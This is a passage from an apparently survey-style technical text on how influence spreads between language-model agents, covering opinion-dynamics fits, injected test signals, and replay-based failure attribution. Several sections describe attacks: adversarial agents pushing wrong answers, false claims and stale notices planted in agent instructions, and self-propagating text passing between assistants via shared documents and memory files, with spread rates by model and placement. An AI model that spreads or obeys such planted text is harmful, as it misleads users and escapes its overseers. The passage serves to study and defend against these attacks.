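*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. Groups of four to eight agents, connected in a star or all to each other, answered multiple-choice questions over ten rounds. The paper's version of the rule also estimates how much of its current opinion each agent retains. Across six models, the rule had an R² of 0.85 to 0.98 when fitted to all rounds. When fitted up to round 7 and run forward, it had an R² of 0.77 to 0.97 for rounds 8 to 10.

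These figures are not comparable with Pokharel and Dantu's because Abedini and colleagues measure the fit to the opinions, not to the changes in them. Suppose opinions have a variance of 0.1 and each moves up or down by 0.05 per round. A forecast of no change then has a mean squared error of 0.0025 and an R² of 0.975 for the next round's opinions, but an R² of zero for the changes if rises and falls balance out. Abedini and colleagues note that the agents usually settle within ten rounds, so the natural benchmark for rounds 8 to 10 is a forecast that repeats the opinions from round 7.

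Their held-out rounds also come from the same runs as the fitted ones, so the fit already reflects where each group is heading. Pokharel and Dantu's test was harder because they had to predict a new run. Predicting a run on a new question would be harder still, because Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* that the fitted parameters change from one question to the next.

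The most important difference is probably that every group in the study by Abedini and colleagues included an attacker, an agent instructed to defend a wrong answer. An agent that never yields fits a rule with a stubbornness term, and it also keeps opinions far enough apart for influence to be visible. The researchers picked the wrong answer at random, so it would rarely match a built-in opinion of the other agents. Movement towards it is therefore much better evidence of peer influence than two agents meeting in the middle.

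The attacker's position mattered too. Abedini and colleagues counted how often the other agents switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, on questions they all answered correctly at the end of a run with no attacker. In groups of six, the average rate was 65% with the attacker at the centre of a star, 33% when every agent read every other, and 24% with the attacker at the edge of a star. The rule predicts this order, but the comparison does not depend on any fit, because the researchers chose where to put the attacker.

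### Known graphs and unknown ones

All four studies estimate influence strengths on a communication graph the researchers already knew, rather than recovering the graph itself. They also used models well behind the 2026 frontier.

| Study | Agents and rounds | Models | Known graph | What the fit estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockers and colleagues | 2 agents, 5 rounds | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, two Mixtral-8x7B versions, GPT-4o-mini, Grok-4.1-fast | one pair | pull of the other agent, built-in opinion, two other biases |
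| Pokharel and Dantu | 3 agents, 5 rounds | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b | ring | one gain for all links, an anchor for each agent |
| Abedini and colleagues | 4 to 8 agents, 10 rounds | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5, Ministral-3-14B | star or complete | stubbornness, retention, weights on neighbours |
| Probine and colleagues | 30 agents (60 in one check), about 10 time steps | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4b | random graphs | a few shared weights; in one test, a weight for each declared link |

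Opinions can in principle reveal an unknown graph, but the analyst needs them from every round. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) covers the case where only the starting and final opinions are available. In that case, different combinations of susceptibility and influence weights fit the data equally well. For example, an agent that puts a weight of 0.5 on its starting opinion and 0.5 on its neighbour's latest one will settle midway between the two. An agent that puts 0.5 on its own latest opinion, 0.25 on its starting opinion and 0.25 on its neighbour's latest one will settle in the same place, although its neighbour has half as much direct influence as in the first case.

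With opinions from every round, the analyst can remove the anchors before looking for links. A proof in *Preserving Privacy of the Influence Structure in Friedkin-Johnsen Systems* (2020) starts by subtracting each round's opinions from the next round's. A constant pull cancels out, which leaves

x(t+1) − x(t) = W [x(t) − x(t−1)]

W can now include a weight for every pair of agents, whether or not the pipeline declares a link between them. The data determine W if no agent's series is a fixed linear combination of the others'. With three agents, each agent has three unknown weights, so the fit needs at least three pairs of successive opinion changes, which take five rounds to produce.

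For example, when the two agents that drift halfway to 0.5 each round start from 0.2 and 0.8, their changes are always equal and opposite, so that run alone cannot determine W. A run starting from 0.6 and 0.8 is also insufficient alone, because the agent at 0.8 always changes three times as much as the other. The two runs together do determine W. In both, each agent's change is half its previous one, and the only W that fits has 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, meaning that neither agent influences the other.

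Subtracting successive scores can amplify noise. If the errors in successive rounds are independent, a difference has twice the error variance of a single score, while the changes being measured shrink as the agents settle. Pokharel and Dantu's ring would make a good first test. An analyst could fit a separate gain for each of the six ordered pairs of agents and check whether the gains are near zero for the three pairs with no declared link.

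## Injecting a signal and following its spread

In the ring of three diagnosing agents, influence was hard to estimate when the agents nearly agreed at the start. An experimenter who can run the pipeline can create disagreement by injecting a signal, much as an engineer feeds a known voltage into a circuit.

### Choosing a test signal

The simplest test signal is an impulse, a change that lasts for one round, like the pulse at the planner in the linear model. A step is a change that stays on. Its response is the running total of the impulse response, so a unit step at the planner raises the reviewer's output to 0.4, then to 0.464, and finally to 0.48. A step's effect is easier to detect in noise, but the experimenter has to subtract each round's value from the next to recover the timing.

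A sentence added to the planner's context in round one stays there in later rounds, where it acts as a step input. To keep it an impulse, the experimenter has to delete it before round two. Anything the planner wrote in response should stay, because it is part of the pipeline's own memory.

A third option is to switch the injection on and off at random, with a separate coin toss for each agent in each round. The response after k rounds is then

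response = (mean output k rounds after "on" − mean output k rounds after "off") / size of injection

For the planner's coin, this gives 0.8 at the coder after one round and 0.4 at the reviewer after two. Because the coins are independent, the effects of the other agents' injections average out. One set of runs can therefore cover every agent, which helps because recovering an unknown network requires a separate injection at each one. The coins are also independent of the round number, so drift shifts both averages equally and cannot be mistaken for influence. However, this method adds noise to each comparison, and averaging it out takes more runs.

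### Control runs and dose

The effect of an injection is the difference between a run with it and a matched run without it. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) had chains of three agents judge whether each of 32 Taiwanese officials should be recalled from office. The chains used nine combinations of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind the 2026 frontier. Every agent read the same official evidence and passed its stance and a written reason to the next. The researchers showed ten social media comments to the first agent only. From each agent's stance, they then subtracted the stance of the agent in the same position, on the same case, in a chain without comments.

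| Stance shift, on a scale from −1 to +1 | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments mostly for recall | +0.171 | +0.105 | +0.078 |
| Comments mostly against recall | −0.066 | −0.058 | −0.047 |

A chain has only one route, so dividing each shift by the one before it gives the gain of each link. The gains are 0.61 and 0.74 for the first set of comments and 0.88 and 0.81 for the second. Linear gains would not depend on the direction of the push, but the difference between the sets is weak evidence against linearity because the researchers selected the two sets differently and the −0.066 is uncertain (p = 0.08).

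The control runs prevented a false conclusion about the order of the models. When Hsu and colleagues compared each agent's judgement in the chain with its judgement on the evidence alone, the order seemed to matter (p = 0.001). But the same differences appeared in chains without injected comments, so they reflected how the models relay judgements in general.

When outputs feed back into later inputs, each injection needs more than one control run, because even two runs without an injection can end with very different results. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* therefore uses several copies of each simulated world, plus a baseline in which agents choose independently.

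Calculating a gain also requires a unit of input, which is hard to define for text. *IF-MAP* (2026) divides the change in a system's performance by the embedding distance between the original and altered prompts. It pools several alterations because each one shows only how the system responds to that particular change. But a larger edit does not always produce a larger response. In the recall experiment, choosing more extreme comments roughly doubled the shift, while showing the agent 50 or 100 comments had no more effect than showing it ten.

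### ValueFlow: eleven doses and 56 values

*ValueFlow* measured dose and response more systematically. A target agent read answers from five peers before giving its own. The researchers pushed some of the peers towards one extreme of a value, such as equality or wealth, and varied the push over 11 configurations. They did this for all 56 values in the Schwartz Value Survey, a psychological questionnaire, and fitted a line for each:

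y = β x̄ + c

Here x̄ is the peers' average score and y is the target's score, both on a scale from 0 to 10. The slope β is the target's gain with respect to x̄.

| Model | Mean β over 56 values |
|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.32 |

All five models are old by late 2026. If the five peers count equally, the gain of each link is β/5, or about 0.11 for Qwen3-8B. β varied more across the values tested than across models. With Qwen3-8B, it was 1.05 for preserving one's public image (95% interval 0.73 to 1.44) but averaged only 0.45 for values concerned with the welfare of others.

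A straight line fitted reasonably well. The median R² was 0.75 with Qwen3-8B and 0.73 with GPT-4o, and the worst fits were mostly for values with a β near zero, where there was little response to explain. A stricter check fitted separate slopes to the five weakest doses and the four strongest. Across the 56 values, the two sets of slopes had a rank correlation of 0.55. *ValueFlow* treats this as a sign that β is stable, but it is also consistent with considerable curvature and with noise in slopes fitted to so few points.

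The target responds to more than its peers' average score. Peers with varied backgrounds moved the target more than near-identical peers with the same average. In a test of ten values, peers that sounded confident but had no planted value moved the target's score over a range of 1.94 points, compared with 6.12 points for peers with a planted value. About a third of the response may therefore come from tone.

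To follow a disturbance over several hops, the researchers arranged Qwen3-8B agents in layers of five, with each agent reading the outputs of all five agents in the previous layer. They disturbed every agent in the first layer. If the response is linear, each later layer should multiply the shift by β.

| β of the value | Predicted after one hop | After two hops | After three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
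| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The shift in the value with the highest β decayed slowly, while the value with the lowest β soon returned to its baseline. This supports the general form of the prediction, but three values are too few to test the exact powers.

The prediction is less accurate in *ValueFlow*'s writing pipeline, where scores stayed near the top of the scale at every stage. For national security, β was 0.81, so two handoffs should have left about 66% of the shift. The scale's upper limit may hide some loss, but the agents' roles also differ. The drafter had to write from the planner's outline, whereas agents in the layered test only had to consider their peers' answers. β therefore describes a model in a particular role and has to be measured again when the role changes. Gains can also differ between links in the same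 chain. *Contagion Networks* (2026) reports gains of 0.25, 0.11 and 0.19 in one chain.

For whole networks, *ValueFlow* defines system susceptibility as the average change in the output agents' scores divided by the intended size of the injected change. The paper tests chains, trees, stars, meshes and layered networks of 4 to 11 agents. An injection had more effect when it entered at a central agent or when more of the output agents were downstream of it. It had less effect at an agent that read many unperturbed peers, because their answers diluted it. The average hides some large effects, as the most affected output agent's score typically changed 2.4 times as much as the average.

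A simple formula based on the share of outputs within reach, the number of peers the injected agent reads, and β explained only 12% of the variation in system susceptibility. In star networks, its predictions correlated negatively with the measurements. The formula is not a fair test of linear gains because it ignores how many hops away each output is and how many peers each later agent averages. *AgentSoV* (2026), which fits a model to runs of the agent system Magentic-One, finds that influence weakens with distance between stages.

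### A codeword and a false claim

The content of an injection determines which kind of influence it measures. Agents have no reason to dispute a random codeword, so its spread shows how readily they copy text. The spread of a false claim also depends on whether agents reject it because of what they know or can check.

Xie and colleagues used a codeword to calibrate their model of spread. They planted a new one in each trial, in a format like #TAG:ABC-1234#, and counted an agent as reached only if its output contained the exact string. Five agents ran for five rounds on each of four known graphs, with 20 trials per graph. The model gives the probability s_i that agent i carries the codeword:

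s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) [1 − Π_j (1 − β s_j(t))]

The product runs over the agents whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one sender passes on the codeword in one round, and δ is the chance that a carrier drops it. This β is different from the slope in *ValueFlow*. The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one sender passes on the codeword.

| Graph | β | δ | Agents reached by the end |
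|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with links in both directions | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fitted curves typically missed the observed coverage by 3 to 7 percentage points. Each fit adjusts two parameters to match four points, so a fairly close match is unsurprising. The fits also start every agent at the average coverage of the first round, which discards information about where the codeword entered.

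The drop in β from 0.92 in the chain to 0.37 in the complete graph is more informative, because β should stay the same across graphs if it describes how an agent handles a single message. An agent in the complete graph reads messages from four senders. If all four messages carry the codeword, the agent's chance of picking it up is 1 − 0.63⁴ = 0.84, close to the 0.92 for the single sender in the chain. Each message seems to count for less when an agent reads more of them, which agrees with the dilution in *ValueFlow*. A β fitted on one graph therefore needs checking before it is used on another.

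False claims spread much less successfully than codewords. Xie and colleagues inserted plainly stated false claims into messages in six agent frameworks. Almost none affected the final product in most settings, but 47% did for MetaGPT on logic and calculation problems. The codeword and false-claim experiments used different tasks and criteria for success, so the difference in their results is not a clean measure of resistance to false claims.

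Resistance also depends on how and where a claim enters. An outdated notice about a data source, placed in the first agent's standing instructions, reached every agent in five of the six frameworks and 89% of agents in the sixth. These teams had only three or four agents. In two star-shaped frameworks, an injection at the central agent reached all the agents, while an injection at a worker reached 10% and 16% of them.

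A codeword test can also miss influence. In the recall experiment, only 5% of the first agents' written reasons repeated a claim from the comments, so a string search would have found almost nothing. Yet the agents behind the other 95% shifted by 0.147. Both tests are worth running on the same link, because if the codeword gets through and the claim does not, the receiver is reading the message but not accepting it.

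### Survival over many hops

Studies of self-propagating text, which causes agents that adopt it to pass it on, measure its spread over longer chains. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated 36 workflows with 3 to 12 personal assistants each, over 10 to 20 time steps. The assistants exchanged no messages, so the text could travel only through documents that their users shared. Hop 1 is when an assistant adopts the text from the planted document, hop 2 is when another adopts it from a document the first assistant wrote, and so on. Hop survival is the share of runs in which the text reaches at least a given hop.

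| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 | Estimated chance of continuing at each hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% | 0.98 |

The raw percentages understate how far the text could have gone because many simulations ended while it was still spreading, including 65 of 69 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The last column corrects for this by counting the text in those runs as having survived to the last hop, but not as having stopped there. Medical trials handle patients who are still alive when the trial ends in the same way.

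A chain continues if at least one reader adopts the text, so its chance of continuing does not measure the gain of a single link. If three assistants read each new document and each adopts the text with probability 0.4, the chain continues with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78. Having more assistants read each document would raise that figure without making any of them more susceptible.

The reproduction number is the average number of agents to which each adopter passes the text. In 12 larger runs of 30 assistants each, it was between 1.3 and 2.1 for early adopters and fell below 1 as new agents ran out. The most active 20% of adopters caused 69% of transmissions, while 53% passed the text to no one. Spread depended heavily on how often assistants encountered the text. Assistants that read a document containing it adopted it 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55%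 of readings by unaffected assistants involved such a document.

A smaller test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash examined how the text gets lost. Agents that held the text in memory left it out of 32% of the documents they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the next two, though the later figures come from few documents. The copies that survived mostly kept the original wording. A model in which each document either includes the text or omits it therefore fits better than a gain, which would describe a signal that fades a little at every hop.

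*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of trials manageable by running the same number of two-agent meetings at each hop, divided among the agents that had adopted the text at the previous hop. The share of meetings that end in adoption estimates p, the probability of adoption per meeting at that hop. The text can keep spreading if each adopter meets more than 1/p other agents.

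For texts that called for a specific action, p stayed roughly constant after a small drop at the second hop. It depended on where the sender had stored the text as well as on the link between the agents. An attempt succeeded 55% of the time if the sender had used the file that the system adds to its instructions in every session, but only 17% if it had used another file. For some texts that promoted an idea, p also held steady while the idea itself faded, so counting adoptions missed a loss that scoring the content revealed. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found differences between models. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the texts on.

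### Where contagion models fit better

Linear gains and contagion models give similar predictions while adoption is rare, because an agent's chance of adopting is then close to the sum of the chances from each sender. The predictions diverge as adoption grows. In the codeword model for the complete graph, if every agent starts with a 20% chance of having adopted the codeword, that chance rises to 41% after one round and 68% after two. The linear version gives 49% and then 121%, which is not a possible probability.

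Thresholds are a more serious problem for linear gains. Baumann and Starnini (*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, 2026) told an agent that m of the k accounts it followed had shared a political post, and asked whether it would share the post too. They asked 200 times for each combination of m and k, using the small model mistral:7b. The agent shared the post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, but 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. The fraction of accounts that shared a post is therefore not enough to predict the agent's response.

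Baumann and Starnini then used these measurements to predict how posts would spread among 1,000 agents on known graphs. The predictions closely matched full simulations with a language model at every node, including the starting share a post needed to take off. On one sparse graph, a post that started with about 1.6% of agents ended with about 73%. A linear model has no such tipping point, because doubling the starting share always doubles the final share. However, these agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the measured response covered everything they could react to. Agents in a pipeline read whole messages, so their responses would be harder to measure completely.

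Adoption also follows an S-shaped curve in other experiments, rising slowly, then steeply, and then levelling off. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) reports this curve for agents that change their answer under pressure from opposing peers. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, find that the threshold varies with the plausibility of the claim, the reliability of its source and the disposition of the agent.

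*ValueFlow*'s nearly straight lines are compatible with this, because each score averages ten answers, and answers that flip at different points can average out to nearly a line. Linear gains are therefore reasonable for graded or averaged signals and modest shifts, but a contagion model is better for a single decision, such as whether the coder adopts a particular library.

Injecting at one agent at a time can miss influence that appears only when several agents agree. Suppose a coder switches library in 2% of runs when one of five advisers recommends it and in 90% when four do. An experimenter who injects at each adviser separately will record a gain near zero for all five and may conclude that no adviser influences the coder. Turning each adviser's injection on or off by a fair coin flip avoids this, because at least four advisers then recommend the library together in 19% of runs.

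Comparing one sender with two is an easy first check. If one sender succeeds 30% of the time, two should succeed 60% of the time if their effects add linearly, or 51% if their chances are independent. A rate well above 60% suggests a threshold.

The experimenter should also switch the injection off and let the run continue. In a linear network with loop gains below one, the outputs return to normal. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that a consensus among their agents sustained itself and was far harder to remove than to establish.

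## Blocking messages and replaying runs

An injection adds something new to a run, but after a failure people usually want to know what would have happened without something already in it, such as the planner's second message. To find out, the experimenter can return the pipeline to an earlier point, change that message and let the agents continue.

### The procedure

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable in a system. Each equation computes its variable from the variables that act on it directly and a random term. In a pipeline, the equation for agent i in round t is

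output_i(t) = f_i(context_i(t), ε_i(t))

where f_i is the language model with its settings, and ε_i(t) stands for the random numbers that choose its words. The context contains earlier outputs and tool results. An intervention, written do(·), sets one variable by hand and leaves the other equations alone. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, implements five for agents: draw an action again from the same model, force a chosen action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that point on.

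Suppose the coder received a message m from the planner and the run later failed. To test m, the experimenter:

1. restores the run to the moment before the coder reads m;
2. lets the pipeline continue from there several times with m unchanged;
3. restores the same moment, replaces m with another message m′, and lets the pipeline continue as many times again;
4. compares the failure rates.

The effect of the change is

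P(failure | history, do(m′)) − P(failure | history, do(m))

The measurement can also stop at the coder's next output. No other agent has acted by then, so comparing only this output isolates the planner's direct influence on the coder in that context. This takes one model call per repetition and avoids the matrix inversion that total responses require. Letting the pipeline continue measures the message's effect through every later route.

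Replays need a control that continues with m unchanged, because a run that failed in the log may succeed when replayed without a fix. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied 62 failed runs in which small models, each working alone, handled tasks in a simulated retail back office. When they restored a random step and repeated the agent's original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a control, such recoveries would be credited to a proposed fix.

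A control can also show that a change did harm when it would otherwise seem to have done nothing. In one of these runs, repeating the original refund at step 42 led to success in three of five continuations, but changing it led to success in none of five, so the change probably made things worse.

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) applies the same idea to social-deduction games, in which agents talk and vote. The researchers replayed days from 30 games with one player's speech rewritten. The players' model, deepseek-chat, can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, its least random setting, so the researchers also ran two unedited replays for each player and day. All the replays reused the same stored model calls up to the first rewritten speech. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) adds a third set of continuations in which the experimenter undoes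 the change. If these still differ from the intact version by more than chance, something other than the intended change is affecting the results.

### Average effects and single runs

The procedure gives an average over possible continuations, whereas a counterfactual concerns one particular run. For example, if a coder failed after reading a message, the counterfactual question is whether it would still have failed without the message if everything else, including the random draws, had been the same.

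The average effect of a message does not show whether removing it would have rescued a particular failed run. Suppose the coder fails in half of the continuations with the message and half of those without it, so the average effect is zero. The message may be irrelevant, with the same random draws leading to failure either way, in which case removing it would have rescued none of the failed runs. Or it may reverse every result, so that each draw that leads to failure with the message leads to success without it, and removing it would have rescued all of them.

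A larger average effect narrows the range. If the coder fails 60% of the time with the message and 20% without it, removing the message would have prevented at least two thirds of the failures, and possibly all of them. A designer needs only the average effect to decide whether to filter the planner's messages, but an investigator assigning blame for one failure needs the counterfactual and can often only bound it.

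Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, separate "pathwise" claims, which need exact replay with shared randomness, from distributional ones, which need only repeated continuations and a suitable control. When they sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, the text matched in none of four comparisons, whereas a system they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. Even exact seeds only partly solve the problem, because the same random number can select different words once two prompts differ. Shah notes that shared random numbers are hard to apply across diverging contexts.

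### What can go wrong in a restart

Random word choice makes an average effect noisy, but more runs reduce the noise. Tool side effects are a worse problem because they bias both the average and the counterfactual, and more runs don't remove that bias. For example, if one continuation saves notes and the next one reads them, the two start from different states.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, restart a pipeline from its log. Up to a chosen point, their system checks that each request matches the recorded one and returns the recorded answer instead of calling the model or tool. Live calls then resume. They tested it on 536 failed runs from three multi-agent frameworks (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One), with deepseek-v4-flash at temperature 0. With the earlier steps fixed this way, replay reproduced the original failure in 80.78% of executions, compared with 67.97% for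 complete reruns.

Luan and colleagues guarantee that the earlier part of a run is restored accurately only if the framework's own code is deterministic and the experimenter resets or isolates any relevant outside state. For example, replaying a recorded reply that a file now exists does not create the file. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores both the external environment and the agent's context, while Shah avoids the problem by using mock tools.

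A checkpoint can appear complete but omit state that affects the rest of the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, and restored copies that matched byte for byte. The continuations still differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a 5% failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate. The snapshots did not include the position in the stream of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Saving that position removed every difference.

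Five restored copies of each state always agreed with each other, so a check that compared only copies would have missed the error. The error invalidates a pathwise claim. It also affects averages, because five copies that share one pattern of tool failures provide only one sample of those failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a fixed program in place of a language model, and its final scores never differed, so their experiment did not measure how much such errors change agents' behaviour.

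### What to put in place of a message

Deleting a message can leave the receiving agent with an unusual prompt. If a coder agent is told to implement the plan below and no plan follows, it may ask for the plan or invent one, and the test then measures its reaction to a broken prompt. Editing only part of an agent's situation causes a similar problem. If the experimenter corrects the agent's history but leaves the damage in its files, the agent faces a combination that a real run might never produce.

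Replacing a message with a neutral one of the same length avoids the gap that deletion leaves. If deletion changes the coder's output and a neutral message does not, the coder was probably reacting to the missing text. The replacement should also keep the original sender, because a message's source can affect how a model responds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which moving the same wrong claim from the model's own reasoning to a user, tool or memory raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

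The experimenter can also ask the planner for a fresh message from the same state, which Shah calls the null intervention. This gives a plausible prompt, but it only shows whether the original message mattered compared with what the planner would usually have written. If the planner recommends the same library in 99% of its messages, drawing a new one will hardly change the coder's output, even if the coder follows every recommendation. To measure the strength of the link, the experimenter has to substitute a different recommendation.

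### Removing links one at a time

*Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tests declared links by blocking them. Its system, E2-Explainer, starts from a known communication graph. For each link, it runs the team five times with the link and five times without it, then compares the average scores. It also checks whether blocking the link makes the final answers less consistent. The paper calls this measure "Granger-style", although it relies on intervention.

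All the agents used the small model Qwen3-8B. The researchers tested links on 40 questions from each of six benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and coding, and trained a small network to predict which links and agents to keep. Removing 25% of the links and 20% of the agents cut token use by 20.1% to 25.6%, depending on the method used to design the graph. Average accuracy rose by 0.44 to 1.09 percentage points. On two benchmarks, a network trained on teams of five agents also worked on teams of six.

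These results are better evidence that E2-Explainer saves tokens than that it maps influence. For one graph-design method, removing 75% of the links and no agents raised average accuracy from 89.63% to 90.13%. But a single agent that sampled several answers scored 88.76%, so communication could add little on these tasks, and few links could have mattered much.

The individual link scores are also noisy. The runs with and without a link are independent from the start, so even messages upstream of the link vary. For a question the team answers correctly half the time, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of 32 percentage points. E2-Explainer sets negative differences to zero, so a link with no effect gets an average task score of about 0.12 on such a question. The error is smaller on questions the team nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and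 training on many questions averages some of it out.

### When either of two routes is enough

Removing one link at a time misses redundancy. Suppose the planner warns that a library has a security flaw, and the warning reaches the reviewer both through the coder's comments and through a shared file. If the reviewer rejects the program whenever it gets the warning by either route, only cutting both routes will change its decision. A method that ranks links by single cuts will score both at zero and may remove both. Li and colleagues do not test combinations of links when scoring them, although they do check the accuracy of the whole pruned team.

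The Shapley value, from game theory, handles this by adding the routes in every possible order and averaging what each contributes on arrival. Let v(S) be the probability of rejection when only the routes in S are open. With two routes A and B, the value of A is

½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

When either route suffices, this is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and B gets the same.

| | Either route suffices | Both routes necessary |
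|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate with no route open | 0 | 0 |
| With only A, or only B, open | 1 | 0 |
| With both open | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of cutting A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ |

The last row shows a limitation of Shapley values. When two routes each have a value of one half, a defender may need to block both, or blocking one may be enough. Shapley values divide credit fairly, but to stop something from spreading, a defender also needs the results of blocking each route alone and both together.

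Shah tested Shapley values on a synthetic model in which a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. The estimates for those steps were 0.44 and 0.45, compared with an exact value of 0.455 for each, and the estimate for a third, irrelevant step was about zero. The number of combinations doubles with each extra step or link, so Shah samples random orders instead of testing every combination.

### Finding the step that decided a failure

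Replay can also make an irrelevant early step appear to have a large effect. Suppose the planner picks a file name, the coder then picks a faulty library 30% of the time, and the run fails whenever it does. In a failed run, redrawing the file name also redraws everything after it, so the failure rate drops from 100% to 30%. Redrawing the library has the same effect. Shah chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which here is the choice of library. Canale and Soulis reach the same answer with a control that keeps the original file name and redraws the steps after it. These runs also fail 30% of the time, so a new name gets no credit.

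Shah's rule found the correct step in a synthetic three-step model. With few runs, it can miss a late step that has a modest effect and pick an earlier one. Shah validated the method only on synthetic models, so its accuracy on real teams of agents is unknown.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes that turn a failed run into a successful one. For each step, a language model writes three corrected versions, and the step counts as responsible if any of them makes the run succeed. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). The runs came from single agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, GPT-5 Chat or Gemini 3 Flash Preview, on problems in arithmetic, programming, web search and medical browsing.

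Only the programming repairs, 201 of the 555, came from re-execution. For the others, a model predicted how the changed run would have ended. The apparent doubling of accuracy on medical browsing, from 30.8% to 61.6%, is therefore a forecast. The programming figures also need checking, since the 523 passes and 488 failures add up to 1,011, more than the 947 tasks.

When continuations are random, taking the best of three attempts can also make a correction look effective by chance. If an unedited restart would succeed 20% of the time, at least one of three restarts would succeed 49% of the time. A successful correction also shows where the run could have been saved, which may not be where it went wrong. For example, a reviewer can rescue a run by catching the coder's error, even though the reviewer didn't cause the failure.

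### Judges that only read the log

Giving a language model the finished log and asking which agent and step caused the failure takes less compute than replaying runs. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, made this a standard task, with expert labels for failures from 127 multi-agent systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in the benchmark's original results, the best automated methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

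Scores have since risen. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model draw a graph of dependencies between steps and predict the result of correcting each candidate step. The best step accuracy was 53.17% with DeepSeek-R1-671B on logs from automatically generated systems, and 24.14% with GPT-5 on logs from hand-built systems. The hand-built systems' logs are much longer, averaging 51.6 steps compared with 8.7. Both models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

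DCFA also uses the correct answer to the task, which an investigator may not have. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, withheld it from their judges. On the automatically generated systems, their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B judge named the right agent 69.05% of the time and the right step 38.10%. All the scores in that test are multiples of 1/42, so it probably used 42 logs, and a single log would change a score by 2.4 percentage points. The judges often blamed agents that verify or retrieve information late in a run, where earlier mistakes first become visible.

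The labels are uncertain. Three people annotated the failures collected by Luan and colleagues, and all three chose the same step in 73.88% of cases. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids some of this uncertainty by replaying part of a run and injecting one error, which produced 12,326 labelled failures. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in Who&When Pro still have several acceptable answers.

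Canale and Soulis score a diagnosis by carrying it out and measuring the result, rather than by comparing it with labels. Each of 13 models read the 62 failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth on this measure, but first on agreement with the step that the other models chose most often. The ranking is unreliable, because no difference between two models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, it is a reason not to treat agreement about a step as proof that the step mattered.

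Pakhomov and Nijkamp conclude that a finished log cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They argue that any claim about what in an agent's history caused its behaviour needs an executed test, or an estimator validated against such tests. They also want a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs, which none of the replay methods they reviewed reports. Their own measurements do not apply the full standard, but the argument does not depend on them, because two failed runs can have identical logs even if removing the planner's message would have saved only one of them.

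Log readers are still useful for deciding what to replay. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) trained a model to predict which events a replay test would mark as important. On kinds of logs it had not been trained on, the model's top five choices included 93% of the target events. The replay test was deterministic, however, so the results of replays with random continuations may be harder to predict.

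## Feedback loops between agents

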